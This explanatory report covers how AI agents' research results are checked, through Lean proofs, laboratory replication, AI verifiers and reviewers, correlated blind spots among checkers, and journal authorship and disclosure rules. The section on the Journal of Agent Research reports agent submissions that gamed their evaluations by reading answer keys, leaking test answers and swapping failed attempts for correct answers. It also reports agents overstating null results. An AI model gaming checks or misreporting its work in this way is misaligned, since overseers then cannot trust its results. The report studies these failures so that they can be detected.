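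Sometimes the Lean proof and the paper differ on the main result itself. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes an OpenAI preprint from November 2026 on how fast the computation needed to multiply two square matrices must grow with their size. The paper's theorem covers methods that use division, but the Lean proof covers only methods without it. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to remove division from such calculations with modest extra computation in many settings, so the gap may be easy to close. Until someone closes it in Lean, a human has to check that part of the theorem.

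There may also be no written proof to compare. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, exists only in Lean. When Torres wrote about it, no one yet understood how it worked. Three mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration to coordinate the checking, extract a human-readable version, and study the new mathematics in it.

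Checking proofs by machine used to be too laborious for most papers, but that is changing fast. In the earlier issue, Torres reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours, a job that had taken 11 days in September 2026. A team of agents that presents a new theorem without a formal proof should now be able to explain why.

After a theorem is proved in Lean, people still have to work out what it means for the public, and this became urgent in November 2026. Anthropic had results from an AI model on lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result, proved in Lean, was a new quantum algorithm for attacking some of these problems. Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers two weeks before publication, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG),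 published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The panel asked whether the attack threatens ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards now coming into use. Both build their keys from blocks of a fixed size, *n* = 256, and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks get larger, which never happens in these standards. Even for the smallest versions, the panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. It advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support and make their systems easy to change. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concludes that the algorithms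 do not break lattice-based cryptography.

Unlike the theorem, this judgment rests on cost estimates, which the panel made with help from AI models, and the panel expects the attack to improve. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on several other systems. No proof can back up a failed search, so the value of the search depends on how hard the agents looked. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A run log should already contain this information.

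### Why a laboratory result needs a new experiment

No program can check whether a drug slows a tumour. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where testing a candidate takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The experiments behind Google's AI co-scientist illustrate how much such tests can confirm.

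*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases in which scientists gave a research goal to a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. The agents proposed hypotheses, debated them and ranked them in a tournament, and people did all the laboratory work.

The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and scientists reviewed the suggestions and chose which to test. Several inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use in patients. This confirms that those drugs affect the cells under laboratory conditions, but many substances that do so later fail in patients because the body breaks them down or they harm healthy tissue.

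For liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, the system suggested new treatment targets among the chemical switches that turn genes on and off. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced scarring in organoids, which are small, lab-grown clumps of human liver tissue. Organoids resemble a liver more closely than a layer of cells, but they lack a blood supply and an immune system, so the result is again a reason for further tests.

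In the bacterial case, by contrast, the experiments came first. Scientists had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not published their answer. They asked the system the same question, and in two days it proposed the same mechanism, in which the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct hypothesis, but it adds nothing to the scientists' existing evidence about the bacteria. The scientists also already knew which question was worth asking, which can take years to work out.

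None of the three cases gives the system's success rate. The scientists picked the leukaemia drugs that looked most promising to them, so a good result reflects their judgment as well as the quality of the system's suggestions. A reader would need to know how the rejected suggestions would have done, and how often an ordinary cancer drug inhibits the same cells. Newer systems need the same comparisons, even though they surely propose better hypotheses than this one, which dates from early 2025.

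Reanalysing the original measurements would not help much if someone had mislabelled a bottle or used contaminated cells, because the fault would be in every reading. A new experiment with fresh materials can expose such a fault. It is more convincing when a different laboratory runs it, since the scientists who first test a system's ideas often have a stake in them. For example, Google's paper includes co-authors from Stanford, Imperial College London and the hospital group Houston Methodist.

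For the leukaemia drugs, the second laboratory could fix its list of drugs before starting and include some that the system had ranked low and a few picked at random. The staff who measure the cells should not know which drug is which. If the laboratory reports every result and the top-ranked drugs clearly outperform the others, this would be evidence both for the drugs' effects and for the system's ability to find such drugs.

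## Using AI agents to check other agents' work

Few teams can afford a second laboratory or a second programmer for every result, so other agents will do much of the checking. An automated verifier can replace a person when the question has a definite answer it can compute, such as whether the code produces the number reported in the abstract. It can't replace a person when the evidence it needs is missing or when the answer depends on what the result means, though its report may look just as thorough in those cases.

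Some checks are already safe to automate. PaperRaven, a literature tool that Torres describes, lets a model propose references but keeps only those that ordinary code can find in two large catalogues of publications. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Google with a wider audit. The audit reran the code behind each reported number, looked for violations of the task's rules, checked that all 1,814 references exist, and compared the written method with the program line by line. The system's papers passed all four checks, and Nam and colleagues call the results "fully verified and reproducible". But the checks don't test whether a result would hold on new data or whether the paper explains it correctly.

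### The study of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, tested how far agents can check one another without people. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv led the study, which Maier summarises. It ran for twelve weeks and grew from one laboratory to five, then 35. People chose the topics and provided the computers and money, but the rules barred them from programming, fixing bugs or changing the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had opened themselves.

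Most of the experiments trained or probed fairly small open-weight language models, so an agent could check almost any result by running code. Few other fields are so well suited to automated checking.

The agents' ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the papers rarely contained numbers from the wrong experiment, which was the main problem in Lee and colleagues' test. It is much weaker evidence that the files were correct, because false results written to a file by a script would also pass this audit.

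In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours. Agents also reported failures freely. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis, and other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit.

The public archive holds the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs. Neither Maier nor Torres mentions run logs among the released material, so outsiders may not be able to count unreported runs.

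### Reading a paper and running its code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each submission.

When the laboratory ran out of credit and the referees stopped, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code in each did not match the claims. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell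 from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The referees could barely distinguish broken drafts from corrected ones by reading the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. In the editor's words, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of the drafts on an editor's desk are broken, an objection from these referees raises the chance that a particular draft is broken from 50% to 11 / (11 + 10), or 52%. Such referees also give authors a reason to hide a weakness, since disclosing it attracts the same objection.

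The referees' criticisms became far more useful once a guest editor tested them, by turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the submitted data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but an editor who assumed that every major criticism overturned the conclusion would have been wrong about half the time. The other 79 major criticisms may still have been correct, since a valid criticism doesn't always change the conclusion.

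### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that no effect exists. For example, if a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +7, the result is not significant, but it is compatible with a useful gain of 5 points. The correct conclusion is that the experiment was too small to tell. An agent that recomputes these numbers will confirm them, but may never question the conclusion drawn from them.

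Agents also misread technical faults as discoveries. In one study, the agents made too many requests to a provider, which sent back thousands of error messages. The study plotted these messages as a "collapse" of self-improvement, and the plot matched the data perfectly.

The main comparison with human research needs similar caution. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for how well their claims fitted the evidence. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty, which is the finding reported in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026).

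The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human-written papers. These results give teams no reason to expect better papers from using agents without that procedure.

The judges' quality scores are also much weaker evidence from this study than the recomputed numbers and the scripts. The judges read only text, and in a separate test all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a basic check in which the alternative was text with its words scrambled.

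### Detection and false alarms

Detection, or recall, is the share of real errors that a verifier finds. To measure it, researchers need papers whose errors they already know.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI verifiers because their project at the University of Zurich had generated 1,000 economics papers with AI between January and April 2026, each evaluating a public policy, and they could not pay experts to read them all. They wrote a codebook of possible errors and tested 80 verifier configurations on papers that each contained a single known error. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. The best models 18 months later, in February 2026, found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

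The 99% figure applies only to papers with a single error of a kind listed in the codebook. Detection fell when a paper contained several errors, as bad papers usually do. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable for deciding which papers people could skip.

A verifier can also reach a high detection rate by objecting to everything, so the rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a project makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A verifier that finds 99% of the errors and also objects to 5% of the correct claims raises about 50 true alarms and 48 false ones. If only ten claims are wrong, it raises ten true alarms and about 50 false ones. Someone has to examine all sixty, and may stop taking them seriously after a few dozen false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether findings were valid, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5,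 so the false-alarm rate that goes with the 99% is unknown.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both rates for the same systems. They made four copies each of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all too recent to be in the models' training data. For each preprint, they left one copy unchanged and planted up to four errors in each of the others, 357 in total. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or the general text, and ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal that differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

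A panel of three AI judges from different developers decided which errors each review had found. For one paper, a researcher repeated the judges' work without seeing their verdicts and agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges counted an error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

The table gives the results for astrophysics. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of planted errors found, and the second is the percentage of objections to the clean copies that were clearly wrong.

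| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Short list of what to check | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 8.7 | 68.9 / 17.1 | 61.3 / 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 19.3 | 53.3 / 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 7.0 | 20.9 / 27.3 | 37.3 / 5.6 |
| Claude Code on Opus 4.7, able to run code | 28.8 / 7.4 | 53.1 / 16.7 | 61.0 / 3.5 |

One model found five times as many errors as another with the same one-sentence request. The short list helped every reviewer find more errors but also produced many more false alarms, most of them about mathematics. A team that looked only at detection would choose the short list for GPT-5.5 and get about five times the false alarm rate of the full instructions.

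The instructions also determined whether Claude Code used its tools. Given the one-sentence request, it read the paper and replied without running any programs, although it could. Given the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors, more than any other system with those instructions. But it never opened any of the cited papers, although it had access to them, and it found only 27% of the citation errors.

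Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models, has to retrieve the papers cited in the work it reviews. It found 70.6% of the errors overall, and 2.8% of its objections to clean papers were wrong. In the astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 29%. Requiring retrieval gave no advantage on the machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature well. Skepthical's citation and number checkers missed errors mainly because they hadn't selected the faulty claims for checking.

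Two results suggest that a reviewing tool's description is a poor guide to how well it finds errors. Two small open models trained to review papers or detect errors found less than 3% of the errors in either field. On the machine learning papers, the capable systems together found 71% of typos and repeated words, but only 45% of more serious faults, such as a method that contradicts the results or evidence with no stated source.

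These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones surely find more errors. The Zurich figure of 99% does not show how many more, because it comes from another field and from papers with one error each.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper. If someone changes 0.6 °C to 6.0 °C in the abstract of the tree study, the results table still shows 0.6, and a careful reader will notice. Dropping the sixty sensors causes no contradiction, because every later number is based on the remaining 340.

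In an experiment reported in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a program that traced each number to its source flagged every inconsistency between a report, its results file and its log, but it could not detect a fabricated result that appeared in all three. An AI model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications, 21 of them for a sound reason. An AI verifier can therefore catch consistent errors, but it has to judge whether a result is plausible instead of looking for a mismatch.

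Missing information is harder still to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by inserting mistakes and deleting text, after models had found nearly all of an easier first set. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, which a careful reviewer would have asked for.

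Many failures in agent-run studies are also omissions, like the omitted fourth run in the bridge study, so a verifier that reads only the paper is likely to do worse on such studies than it did in tests with planted errors.

A verifier's score also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Litvak spread the errors evenly over many categories, but nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. If AI systems miss the most common kinds, a verifier with a score of 71 could find far fewer than 71% of the errors in real papers. Planted errors that an AI model invented, as in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, may also be the kind that models tend to check for.

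Planted errors are therefore probably easier to catch than natural ones, but this is not proven. Some natural errors are obvious, like the placeholder section in one of The AI Scientist's papers. Settling the question requires experts to go through real papers and record the errors they find, which is expensive.

### When checkers miss the same errors

Adding more checkers may catch errors that one checker misses. If three checkers each miss 20% of the errors in a study, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of the errors escape all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

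Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are common to all three, so all three miss the same 10% of the errors. Each checker also misses 10 of the remaining 90 errors in every 100, but if these misses are independent, the chance that all three miss any given one is only (10/90)³, which adds about 0.1%. In total, about 10% of the errors go undetected, more than twelve times as many as if all misses were independent. In a project with 200 errors, that is about 20 instead of one or two, and using ten checkers that all miss the same 10% would still leave 20.

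Agents share blind spots. Torres summarises a first-hand account by Shen, who took part in a protein design competition in autumn 2026. Shen's team divided its agents into a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer. The separate reviewer helped but could not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns of the same problem in economic theory, where a flawed intermediate result would go unnoticed if both the proposing and the checking model accepted it.

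Laboratory tests do not depend on a model's assumptions. According to Anthropic and Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition*, the sponsors set aside more than a million dollars to make and test over 5,000 proteins. But an AI model followed a prompt to choose which submissions to test. Shen notes that the organisers published the prompt but did not document the software that ran it. If the selecting model and the designing models make the same mistake about what makes a good protein, the designs that would reveal the mistake may never be tested.

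Evidence modestly supports the usual advice to use checkers from different developers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found that repetition caught no additional errors, whereas pooling those models raised the total from 71 to 91. By contrast, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors. The two most similar models in that test came from different developers. It did help to pair a model that rarely committed to an answer with one that readily did.

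Using checkers with different methods may matter more than using models from different companies. Skepthical and Claude Code both rely partly on Claude Opus 4.7, yet whether one caught a numerical error in astrophysics was almost unrelated to whether the other did. Skepthical missed 20% of these errors and Claude Code missed 9%, so together they should miss only about 2%. Their detections of citation errors were also nearly unrelated, but each missed so many that both would miss about 40%.

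Taking a majority vote among checkers works well when they err independently, but it can do harm when they share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports better results than majority voting from giving less weight to models that tend to err together.

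To find errors, it is usually better to collect every objection and test each one, as the guest editor did with the 276 criticisms, than to take a vote. If one checker out of nine points to a line of code that replaces failed attempts with correct answers, anyone can look at the line. The other eight checkers' silence is no evidence that the line is harmless, because they may have missed it. Testing takes more work than counting votes, but it removes many of the false alarms that pooling objections adds.

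### Setting up the checks

A team can act on this evidence with a simple setup. It should first give the checker everything the authors had: the registered plan, the code, the raw data and the full list of runs. Access alone is not enough, as Claude Code showed when it left references unopened. The software should therefore require each check, record that it took place and list the claims that no checker selected.

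At least one checker should come from a different developer than the agents that did the work, and at least one should use a different method, such as recomputing the main results with an ordinary program. Torres describes MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for agents, which draws its review panels from different model families where it can. Large panels are rarely worth the money. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

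The team also has to find out how good its checkers are. *Pramana* (2026) points out that if one AI judge is used to measure another, someone then has to measure the second judge. The team can avoid this by planting errors, because it already knows where they are. The errors should resemble the failures that agents produce, so the team might delete a run, swap a baseline's score with the new method's or remove a rule for excluding data. It should make these changes in copies of its own studies, leave some copies unchanged to count false alarms, and not tell any agent which copies it changed.

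Suppose the team plants 20 errors, and the verifier finds 16 of them along with 40 real errors that people confirm. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the verifier has found about 80% of the real errors, so about ten remain. If real errors are harder to find, more remain. Even finding all 20 planted errors wouldn't show that the verifier catches every error, because a verifier that misses 14% of errors still has a 5% chance of finding all 20.

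People should therefore review a sample of the claims the verifier has passed, not only those it has flagged, because any errors it missed are among the passed claims. The sample should be random because the verifier's own confidence is a poor guide to where those errors are. As with unchecked claims, finding no errors in a sample of 59 suggests an error rate below 5%.

A person needs to review the main conclusions, even those outside the sample. Someone who compared the 936 agents' abstracts with the confidence intervals could have caught most of the overclaimed null results in a few minutes each.

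## Disclosing the agents' work and naming who is responsible

People may have made only a few of the decisions in a paper produced by a team of agents. A journal will still ask for human authors and a statement of what the AI did. If readers doubt the 91.3% in the bridge study, they need to know how the team got that number and whom to ask about it.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Under *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), people credited as authors must understand that they are accountable for the published work. Many medical journals follow ICMJE's recommendations. Its *Use of AI by Authors* excludes chatbots and similar tools from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds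 that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity.

Both bodies wrote with tools such as ChatGPT in mind. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) conclude that the argument still holds when agents do the research themselves. Their paper, *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, appeared online in *Frontiers in Genetics* in September.

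Resnik and colleagues distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but people hold the parent responsible, because the parent had a duty to supervise the child and could understand that duty. An agent that invents a number has caused a false result, but in their view it does not understand a duty to be honest and has no inner motivation to fulfil one. It also cannot give valid consent to publication, which many journals require from every author.

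Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have moral understanding, and Resnik and colleagues accept that future systems might. Journals can keep their rule without settling the question, because an agent has no job or reputation to lose, and its developer may have withdrawn the model by the time a reader writes in. A human author can be hard to reach too, but a university or journal has some power over that person.

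Some critics would drop the ban because nobody can reliably tell AI-written text from human text. Resnik and colleagues reply that ghost authorship was wrong even though editors could never reliably tell which human wrote a paper. Others expect the law to treat AI systems as persons, as it treats companies, but US companies have had legal rights for over 130 years and still cannot be named as inventors on a patent.

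If agents cannot be authors, the people who use them take on three duties:

- **Oversight.** Scientists should stay engaged throughout the study and treat an agent as if it were a graduate student or junior researcher who will make mistakes and needs criticism.
- **Disclosure.** They should report exactly what the agent contributed, for example whether it designed the experiments or only ran them, along with its name, version and training data. Authors can rarely provide the last item, because developers of closed models seldom publish it.
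- **Accountability.** After publication, they should answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to any allegation of misconduct.

### Answering for work that nobody followed

It is hard to see how anyone can vouch for work that no person fully followed. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for instance, would need months to review what their agents wrote. In *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, a Chinese newspaper article on AI as a research partner, Jia (2026) asks whether it is reasonable to hold researchers fully responsible for the output of a black box. Resnik and colleagues concede that researchers may not know every decision an autonomous agent made, and note that people do not usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for what its staff do wrong.

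There may even be nobody left to name as an author if agents did almost everything and a person only read the draft, because that person has not contributed enough to qualify.

Resnik and colleagues argue that people should contribute more to the research, from the start and at each important decision. If it is too late for that, they say a person can still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, but they consider this second best. The alternative is that nobody is responsible for an invented result, which they regard as morally indefensible.

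This is a good reason to make someone answerable, but naming a person on a paper does not tell them what happened. However, vouching for a result has never required following every step. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, for example, makes each author accountable for ensuring that questions about any part of the work are "appropriately investigated and resolved". A doctor who co-authors a clinical trial may be unable to check the statistician's code, but can ask the statistician about it.

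An agent is a poor substitute for that statistician because its account of its own reasoning may be unreliable, so people have to rely on records and independent checks instead. For example, mathematicians could check Levent Alpöge's Lean proof before anyone understood it. In the bridge study, the project leader can take responsibility for the 91.3% if the log lists all five runs and a colleague has recomputed the figure with new code.

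Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University whom Jia interviewed, has built this into her system. It divides an empirical study into seven steps and gives each to a different agent. Every study ends with a complete program that a researcher can rerun on the original data to confirm that the results match the report. Zhu considers this step indispensable, and people still make the key decisions.

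The objection therefore holds for work that nobody has checked, and authors should not present the findings of such work as established. They can check a claim, cut it or label it as unchecked. This will slow some projects a great deal. Resnik and colleagues accept this delay for now, although they expect that some routine work, such as screening molecules, could become highly automated.

### What journals require

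Almost every journal with an AI policy now requires disclosure. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 32 journals, most of them in orthopaedics, and found that 29 had a policy and 28 required authors to disclose AI use. An earlier study of a different sample found that only 24% of journals had policies in October 2023. Journals differ on where the disclosure should go. Eleven ask for it in the Methods section and four in a separate section, while others ask for it in the cover letter or in several places, or do not specify.

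The table compares seven sets of rules. The rows for Springer Nature and *Science* give the wording each adopted in 2023, which may have changed since.

| Body | Authorship | What to disclose | Where | Are agents addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | People only | Which tool, how and for what purpose | Cover letter and the relevant part of the paper | No; examples are language models, chatbots and image creators |
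| COPE | People only | Which tool and how, for writing, images, and collecting or analysing data | Materials and Methods, or similar | No |
| Elsevier, August 2026 | People only | Tool, purpose and extent of oversight; for research use, also version and developer | Separate declaration for writing; Methods for research | Yes, as aids to reading, finding ideas and writing |
| Springer Nature, 2023 | People only | Use of a large language model | Methods, or another suitable part | No |
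| *Science*, 2023 | People only | Tool, version and full prompts | Cover letter, acknowledgements and Methods | No |
| Oxford University Press, September 2026 | Authors must review and verify AI content | Any significant use | The announcement does not specify a place | Not in the announcement |
| PLOS, revised 2026 | People only | Tools, how authors used them and checked the output, and what they affected | Methods or Acknowledgements | Not by name; covers any AI contribution to a study |

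The ICMJE entry combines the committee's rules for authors with the general principles in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of a section that the committee added in its January update (ICMJE, 2026). Elsevier announced its changes in August in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026). The PLOS entry draws on PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*.

Only Elsevier's policy names AI agents, and it describes them as helpers that synthesise literature, identify research gaps and suggest ideas, not as teams that carry out a study. The other rules have to be extended to agent teams. This is easy with the COPE and PLOS rules, which cover data analysis or any contribution to a study. It is harder with rules that mainly concern writing, because an author could accurately describe the agent that wrote the paper and never mention the one that ran the experiments.

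A few other policies fit agent teams better. The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to disclose AI use in the research as well as in the manuscript. In *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, Reiter and Berinsky (2026) ask authors to specify the tasks AI was used for, both in the paper and in a questionnaire at submission. *AI and authorship*, a set of norms from September 2026, lists "analytic agents" and calls for disclosure of the model version, the provider, the period of use and the tasks. The American Physical Society updated its policy in June, and according to the trade news service Knowledgespeak, authors must now also describe how they verified the output.

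Two of the publishers' rules are hard to apply when agents choose the research question. Elsevier wants a manuscript to reflect the author's own analysis, insights and ideas. PLOS wants every statement of a hypothesis, interpretation or conclusion in AI-written text to represent the authors' own ideas, and treats a breach of its AI policy as misrepresentation. Fujimura's agents formulated their own research question. If the rules are read strictly, an author who disclosed this would be admitting to a breach. A looser reading lets an author adopt an agent's hypothesis after examining it, if the author is ready to defend it. The looser reading is more sensible, because the strict one gives authors a reason to hide where an idea came from. Publishers should state which reading they intend.

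In 2026, PLOS brought its AI policies together, added answers to common questions and clarified what authors must disclose, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*. Routledge (2026) explained the changes to *PLOS Medicine* readers on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, reports in its guide *PLOS ONE's AI Policy* that PLOS does not require authors to disclose AI use for improving language and asks them to disclose AI use in figures in the legend.

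Some journals in China go much further and refuse manuscripts that AI has written or even polished. BJPS (2026), the new policy of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, is also deliberately restrictive. The journal's editors think being too strict is less risky than being too permissive, and they see philosophy as work by persons, for persons, that aims at understanding as well as truth.

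A ban on AI-written text would require a person to write the paper, though agents could still run the experiments. Gao Zefeng, a physicist at Renmin University of China, already asks this of students, according to Jia. They may use AI to help with code, but they must analyse the results and write the paper themselves. Such a rule forces someone to think about what the results mean, but it would do little about the faults in code and unreported runs that cause many of the failures in agent-run studies.

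### A draft global standard

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard intended to replace this patchwork. The draft was written for the second of three consultations, which ran from July to October. The International Science Council, the publishers' association STM, COPE and the Global Young Academy support the project. The standard would apply only to peer-reviewed articles, but it would cover AI agents as well as language models.

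Under the draft, authors should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. The test is whether a reviewer or reader in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how the authors did the research or to judge whether it is reliable. Several minor uses can together require disclosure, but spellchecking and formatting generally do not.

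In the tree study, dropping the sixty sensors would clearly count, since an expert would normally make that decision. It would count even if the researcher later checked it and agreed. Weaver and colleagues considered a numerical threshold but found no clear way to calculate what share of a result AI had influenced. That seems right, because the agent's decision about the sensors might take up one line of code and still change the paper's conclusion.

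Almost any study by a team of agents would be above this threshold, so its authors mainly need to know how to describe what the agents did. The draft offers 18 categories of task:

| Stage | Categories |
|---|---|
| Ideas and literature | Idea generation; hypothesis development; literature search; literature summarisation |
| Design | Study design; data collection methods; data analysis plan |
| Data and code | Data collection; data creation; writing, refining or auditing code; cleaning or auditing data |
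| Analysis | Quantitative analysis; qualitative analysis; data visualisation |
| Presentation | Figures and images; drafting text; translation; editing or rewriting |

The list doesn't cover everything agent teams do. It has no category for interpreting results, although the draft mentions interpretation when explaining the threshold. It includes auditing only for code and data, so an agent that reviews the whole paper doesn't clearly fit any category. The draft also leaves out project management, on the grounds that AI use there is unlikely to affect what an article reports. But a planner agent decides which experiments to launch and when to stop, so this reasoning may apply to managing a person's calendar but not to planning research. A category for coordinating other agents would cover the planner's work.

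Another question in the draft is whether every article should include a statement, even if the authors used no AI. At present, when an article has no statement, its authors may have used no AI, used it only in minor ways, hidden their use or never thought about the question. Many respondents in the first round wanted a mandatory statement, like the declaration that authors have no conflict of interest. Opponents say the requirement would single out AI, add to everyone's paperwork and perhaps soon become outdated.

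The case for a mandatory statement is stronger. The statement need only be one sentence, and an author hiding substantial AI use would have to write something false instead of just leaving something out. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that every manuscript published in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now needs an explicit AI disclosure statement.

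People disagree more sharply over whether authors should describe how they verified the AI's work. The sample wordings in the draft range from one sentence declaring that the authors reviewed and edited everything to an account of who reran which analysis and compared it with which data. Supporters argue that people can show they exercised oversight only by describing it. Critics consider the extra work disproportionate.

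The critics have a point about papers in which AI only tidied the English, because readers can judge the text for themselves, but the faults in an agent-run study are often in files that readers never open. A general assurance doesn't help them. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, could not truthfully have given one for all their agents' drafts. A reasonable compromise would require authors to describe in the article how they checked their main claims and put the rest in an archive. The consultation also includes the question of whether authors should list what they could not check. Those who use agent teams should, so that reviewers know where to look first.

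### How often authors disclose, and why many do not

Authors rarely report using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, one on submissions to the *JAMA* Network journals and the other on submissions to the *BMJ* journals. They found disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7%. In the *JAMA* Network journals, 68% of the disclosures were about correcting or refining language. Both letters cover medical journals, and neither measures how often authors disclose the use of agents.

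Surveys suggest that many more researchers use AI than disclose it. In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide, 68% said they use AI chatbots for research (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Editing the write-up was one of the most common uses, at 45%, which is about eight times the higher of the two disclosure rates.

The gap is large enough that many authors are probably leaving out uses they should report, but concealment does not explain all of it. The survey covers research in general across all fields, while the letters count single submissions. Many journals also exempt grammar checks from disclosure.

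Confusion about the rules is one reason some researchers don't disclose their AI use. In the Oxford survey, 74% of respondents were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and one reported hiding it altogether because there were no clear rules. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure for AI that revises or edits a text but not for AI that checks grammar, and that the boundary between the two is unclear.

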